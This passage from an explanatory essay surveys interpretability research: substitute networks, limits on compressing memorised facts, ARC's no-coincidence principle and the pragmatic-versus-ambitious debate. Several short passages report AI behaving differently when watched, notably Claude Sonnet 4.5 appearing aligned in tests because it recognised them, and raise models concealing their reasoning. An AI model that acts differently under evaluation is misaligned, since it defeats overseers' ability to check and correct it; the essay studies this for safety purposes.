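Some cells for Astra in Kundu's comparison are blank because the original study had no matching test, not because a run failed. The replication also lacks a few checks. Claude attributed the agreeable behaviour to heads that copy the user's answer, but Kundu did not test this by removing those heads. In an experiment on improving a model's mathematics by editing its weights, Kundu evaluated the main model on three benchmarks but the Gemma control on only one.

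Claude also repaired two failing control policies, for a car that must climb a hill and for a lunar lander. The edited car policies succeeded in at least 99.9 per cent of trials, and the best edited lander policy in 85.6 per cent. All ten edits inserted a textbook controller into a few neurons and overrode or disconnected the trained ones, rather than fixing what the network had learned.

### Exact for which network?

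These methods differ in which network they describe and in what remains approximate:

| Method | Network described | Exact part | Approximate part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training | A new network with few connections | The connections listed in a circuit | The claim that the rest doesn't matter for the task |
| Bilinear layers | A new network with different layers | Each layer's output, using all its modes | Any summary that keeps only the strongest modes |
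| Parameter decomposition | The original network | The sum of all the pieces and Δ | The claim that a few pieces are enough for each input |
| Written weights | A new network, with no trained original | The rule that sets the weights | On language tasks, the answers |

Only parameter decomposition describes a network trained in the usual way, and its useful claim is approximate. The other methods give more exact descriptions of networks that hardly anyone uses. A critic can object that understanding a substitute doesn't explain the original, because two networks can behave alike but work differently. Muşat's transformers, for example, learned different circuits for the same task.

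Gao and colleagues responded by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. Training also requires that a computation can switch between the models partway through and still give the dense model's output.

To test the link, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's record of the quote type from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of producing a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases suggest that the models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model processes it through the same few connections.

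There is also some evidence that unlinked sparse and dense models share mechanisms. Long lists, which cause errors in the sparse model's bracket counter, also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. We would expect this if the dense models also average over the text, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues don't expect to replace or fully explain the largest models this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for circuits that recur in larger models. They also propose training a linked sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a model does.

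Bushnaq and colleagues work with the original weights to avoid substitutes, and they object to transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs. In their tests, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on the same range of objectives, though the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained for.

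Mehta and colleagues suggest that agents could also write an interpretable network to imitate an existing one. Kundu's repaired policies steer the car and the lander well, but the inserted controller doesn't explain the trained network, so imitating a network well wouldn't be enough to explain it.

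## Whether learned knowledge can have a short exact description

The networks that Claude wrote were tiny for algorithmic tasks but much larger for language tasks. One of the larger ones relies on a long list of word patterns that no short rule generates. A large language model stores far more than that, including birthdays, place names and the plots of novels. This suggests an argument against exact description that has nothing to do with symmetry:

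1. A language model stores a great many facts that don't follow from one another.
2. Unrelated facts can't be compressed.
3. An exact description of the model has to determine all its answers, so it has to contain the facts.

If all three premises hold, any exact description is at least about as long as the stored facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar point in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They add that if someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large.

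### A network that has memorised a phone book

Suppose a phone book lists a million people with random seven-digit numbers. Each number takes log₂(10⁷), or about 23.3 bits, so a kilobyte holds about 350 numbers and the whole book takes 23.3 million bits. The second premise follows from counting, as it did for random Latin squares. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in a million such phone books can be described in a way that saves more than 20 bits. A network that gives the right number for every name must hold all the information in the book, and so must any exact description of the network.

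A network that takes any phone book as input and sorts its entries by number doesn't need to store any of them, and its exact description is a few lines long. A million entries have about 2^(18.5 million) possible orders, but all the variety in the network's outputs comes from the input. The argument therefore limits how short an exact description of what a network has stored can be, regardless of how complicated its behaviour looks.

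Real facts fall between these cases. Phone numbers in one town often start with the same digits, and a person's birthplace is a good clue to their native language. Such regularities shorten the list of facts but leave some that nobody can deduce.

Two published estimates indicate how long that list could be. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact was repeated often enough in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. The phone book would fill a network of 12 million parameters at the first rate, or 6.5 million at the second.

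A model with a trillion parameters could hold between 250 and 450 gigabytes of facts. If it held anywhere near that much, a self-contained exact description could not fit in a kilobyte. But models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so the facts could account for at most an eighth to a quarter of the file, which would still allow a description several times shorter than the weights. These figures are capacities measured on artificial data, and they don't show how much of an ordinary language model consists of memorised facts.

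### Taking the facts as given

The third premise assumes that a description has to be self-contained. A description could instead take the facts as input and explain only how the network stores and retrieves them, as the formula for word embeddings takes a table of co-occurrences as input.

An associative memory shows what this could look like. Give each person a random list of d numbers, v, and each phone number another random list, u, all scaled to length 1. Then store the whole phone book in one matrix:

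W = Σ over all entries of u(number) v(person)ᵀ

We look someone up by multiplying W by that person's v. The result is the u of the right number plus a wrong u from every other entry, each scaled by the overlap between two random lists, typically around 1/√d. We then compare the result with each u in turn. The right number scores about 1, and a wrong one typically scores around √N/d, positive or negative, where N is the number of entries. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, wrong scores are typically around 0.1, and even the highest usually stays below 0.5, so the lookup almost always returns the right number. W's million weights therefore store ten times as many entries as there are perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions.

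*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the capacity of associative memories grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. It also proves that a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP can use either part as an associative memory for facts.

The formula for W explains some of the memory's behavior, because it predicts how many entries fit and which people the memory will confuse. A critic could still compare it to the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues constructed, but the formula for that table gives every weight without explaining anything. The formula for W can't explain why a particular person has a particular number, but if the numbers are random, there is no reason to find.

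Two measures from computer science capture the difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which for the phone book is about 23.3 million bits. Sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. For the phone book, that set is all lists of a million seven-digit numbers, so its sophistication is tiny. Winer reports that ARC's current best guess is to describe a network's structure using ideas like these.

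Kolmogorov complexity can also be misleadingly low. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so it has a short exact description. But using that description would require repeating the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

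### Where facts and machinery mix

A trained language model does not come with a separate list of the facts it has learned. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, summarise their earlier work as finding that models implement facts in a distributed but interpretable way, so each fact depends on many neurons. They also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is some evidence that training can change how a model retrieves knowledge without changing what it stores.

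It can also be unclear what counts as a fact. If a model answers that Giovanni Rossi speaks Italian, it may have stored this about him or inferred it from his name. One network can store 7 × 8 = 56 while another calculates it. A description that takes the facts as input has to separate what is stored from what is inferred or calculated in every such case, and this can't be determined from the model's answers alone.

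A further problem is that a network's average behaviour depends on its inputs, which come from the world. Winer points out that we can only measure, not deduce, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer considers sampling acceptable here because nature hasn't been optimised to mislead us, whereas training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us.

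Combining the two can be more accurate than sampling alone. Suppose a model squares its input, and the inputs come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. We could average the model's outputs on T samples, or we could use the samples only to estimate the mean and then calculate the expected output from that estimate. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is about 6/T for the first method and 4/T for the second. ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem, and nobody has a distribution as simple as a Gaussian to fit to text.

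### Does every surprising regularity have a reason?

Once we set the facts aside, the machinery can have a short description only if it has an explanation. ARC is confident that it does because of the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. According to this principle, when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for an imbalance. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation.

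A coincidence needs an explanation only if it happens much more often than chance predicts. Hilton explains that if 10 bits are enough to specify a possibility that should occur 1 per cent of the time, we should expect about ten occurrences among the 1,024 possibilities. A number in the phone book that happens to match someone's birthday is a small coincidence of this kind. Recalling all million numbers is too much to put down to chance, and a network can do it because it was trained on the book. The explanation of that network may have to be as long as the book, but it could still count as full understanding under surprise accounting, because the training must have used at least as many bits of optimisation as the explanation contains.

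ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states the idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits through a series of steps that can each be undone. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,024 of them would give outputs ending in ten zeros too, and the probability that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

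Some circuits have this property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts any circuit with the property when given the right, reasonably short advice for that circuit, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

The conjecture uses 99 per cent because 100 per cent would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most computer scientists think is false. The weaker version lets the checker accept good evidence instead of proof. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change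 direction.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano supports the general principle with the record of science. When people simulate billiard balls or test a search algorithm and get a surprising result, in essentially every case they eventually understand it well enough to predict it. That record is encouraging but selective, because people mostly study phenomena simple enough to notice, whereas a trained network contains regularities that no person picked out.

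### Scrambled programs

Even if every regularity has an explanation, finding it may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs without changing what they compute, and if two programs of the same length give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. This holds even if one program looks up its answers in a table and the other calculates them.

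This does not refute the no-coincidence principle, because an explanation still exists. Whoever scrambled the program could publish the original and the random choices used, and anyone could check them by repeating the scrambling. But no method can efficiently recover the structure of every program from its scrambled code alone.

There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks this thoroughly, and the modular addition networks are very tidy. ARC worries about scrambling because it wants methods that would work even on a model that conceals its reasoning. It proposes recording structure during training, before any scrambling hides it, as in the "train and explain" version of its principle.

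The plan has several weaknesses:

- Nobody knows how to do the recording. Winer admits that ARC has no complete way of encoding structure and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Winer would regard continued failure on toy examples as "a huge red flag".
- Structure may not appear in recognisable pieces. Training changes all the weights slightly at every step, and there may be no moment when a new mechanism is easy to see.
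- The method can't help someone who has only the finished weights.

Christiano sees reason for hope because mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex regularities, so he reasons that perhaps it can find their explanations too. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

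### Full understanding or useful tools?

Researchers who accept most of this still disagree about what to aim for. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is misguided. Besides raising the problem of size, they argue that compressing a model loses its unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. This objection is serious for near-exact descriptions, because a remainder that is small on average could still contain every dangerous case. They also criticise the field's record, citing a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts the researchers identified did less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

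Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, studying and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons. They compare this to meteorology, which doesn't trace every molecule in the air. But the comparison also partly supports ARC's approach, because weather forecasts use precise equations for airflow that average over the molecules, and ARC is looking for something close to such an equation for neural networks.

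Complete access to a system makes it possible to study but doesn't guarantee a short description. People often answer such scepticism by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't deterred by much messier ones. The phone-book network is also closed and deterministic, but it has no short exact description.

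Google DeepMind's interpretability team holds a middle position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from complete reverse engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. They now choose a practical problem, start with the simplest method, and measure success on a task that stands in for the real goal. They don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time.

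Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They discovered this without needing a full description of the model.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features. They kept reducing the reconstruction error, and now say it was unclear what a lower but still non-zero error meant. When they tested classifiers built on these features, the classifiers mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data. A measured error is therefore informative only if we know how much error a particular use can tolerate.

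Leo Gao, first author of the work on sparse transformers, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements, since a debugger exposes wrong assumptions that programmers didn't know they had made. Gao also expects a method that people understand to be more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. But Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao considers a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, from 2018, a realistic next goal.

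The first commenter on Gao's essay returned to the problem of length, arguing that AI models inherit much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Looking up only the details needed for one question doesn't solve this, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could still make the answer wrong, and ruling that out requires examining everything in the model.

ARC avoids part of this objection because a program would do the examining instead of a person. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. It also criticises the ambitious side for working on partial explanations of huge models when nobody can fully explain models with a few hundred parameters.

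### Changes of view in 2026

Some researchers became more optimistic about finding readable parts inside large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, including a well-known example that Cammarata helped to find. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, looked at the positive and negative sides of neurons separately. About 90 per cent of the sides examined had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable.

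Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs may have started with one job and gradually added related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Labels also leave out exactly how strongly a neuron responds to each text. To turn a list of labels into a near-exact description, researchers would have to replace the neurons' real activity with activity predicted from the labels and measure how much worse the model gets. Gao proposes a test of this kind.

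The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of texts behind such results is crucial, because a theory should predict what happens in new situations as well as explain familiar ones. The critic wants the methods tested on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a compressed description to lose unusual cases like these.

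Meanwhile, the large laboratories moved further towards practical work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus over the past year from fully understanding models to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. ARC moved in the opposite direction that year, when Christiano returned to lead it and announced plans to expand.
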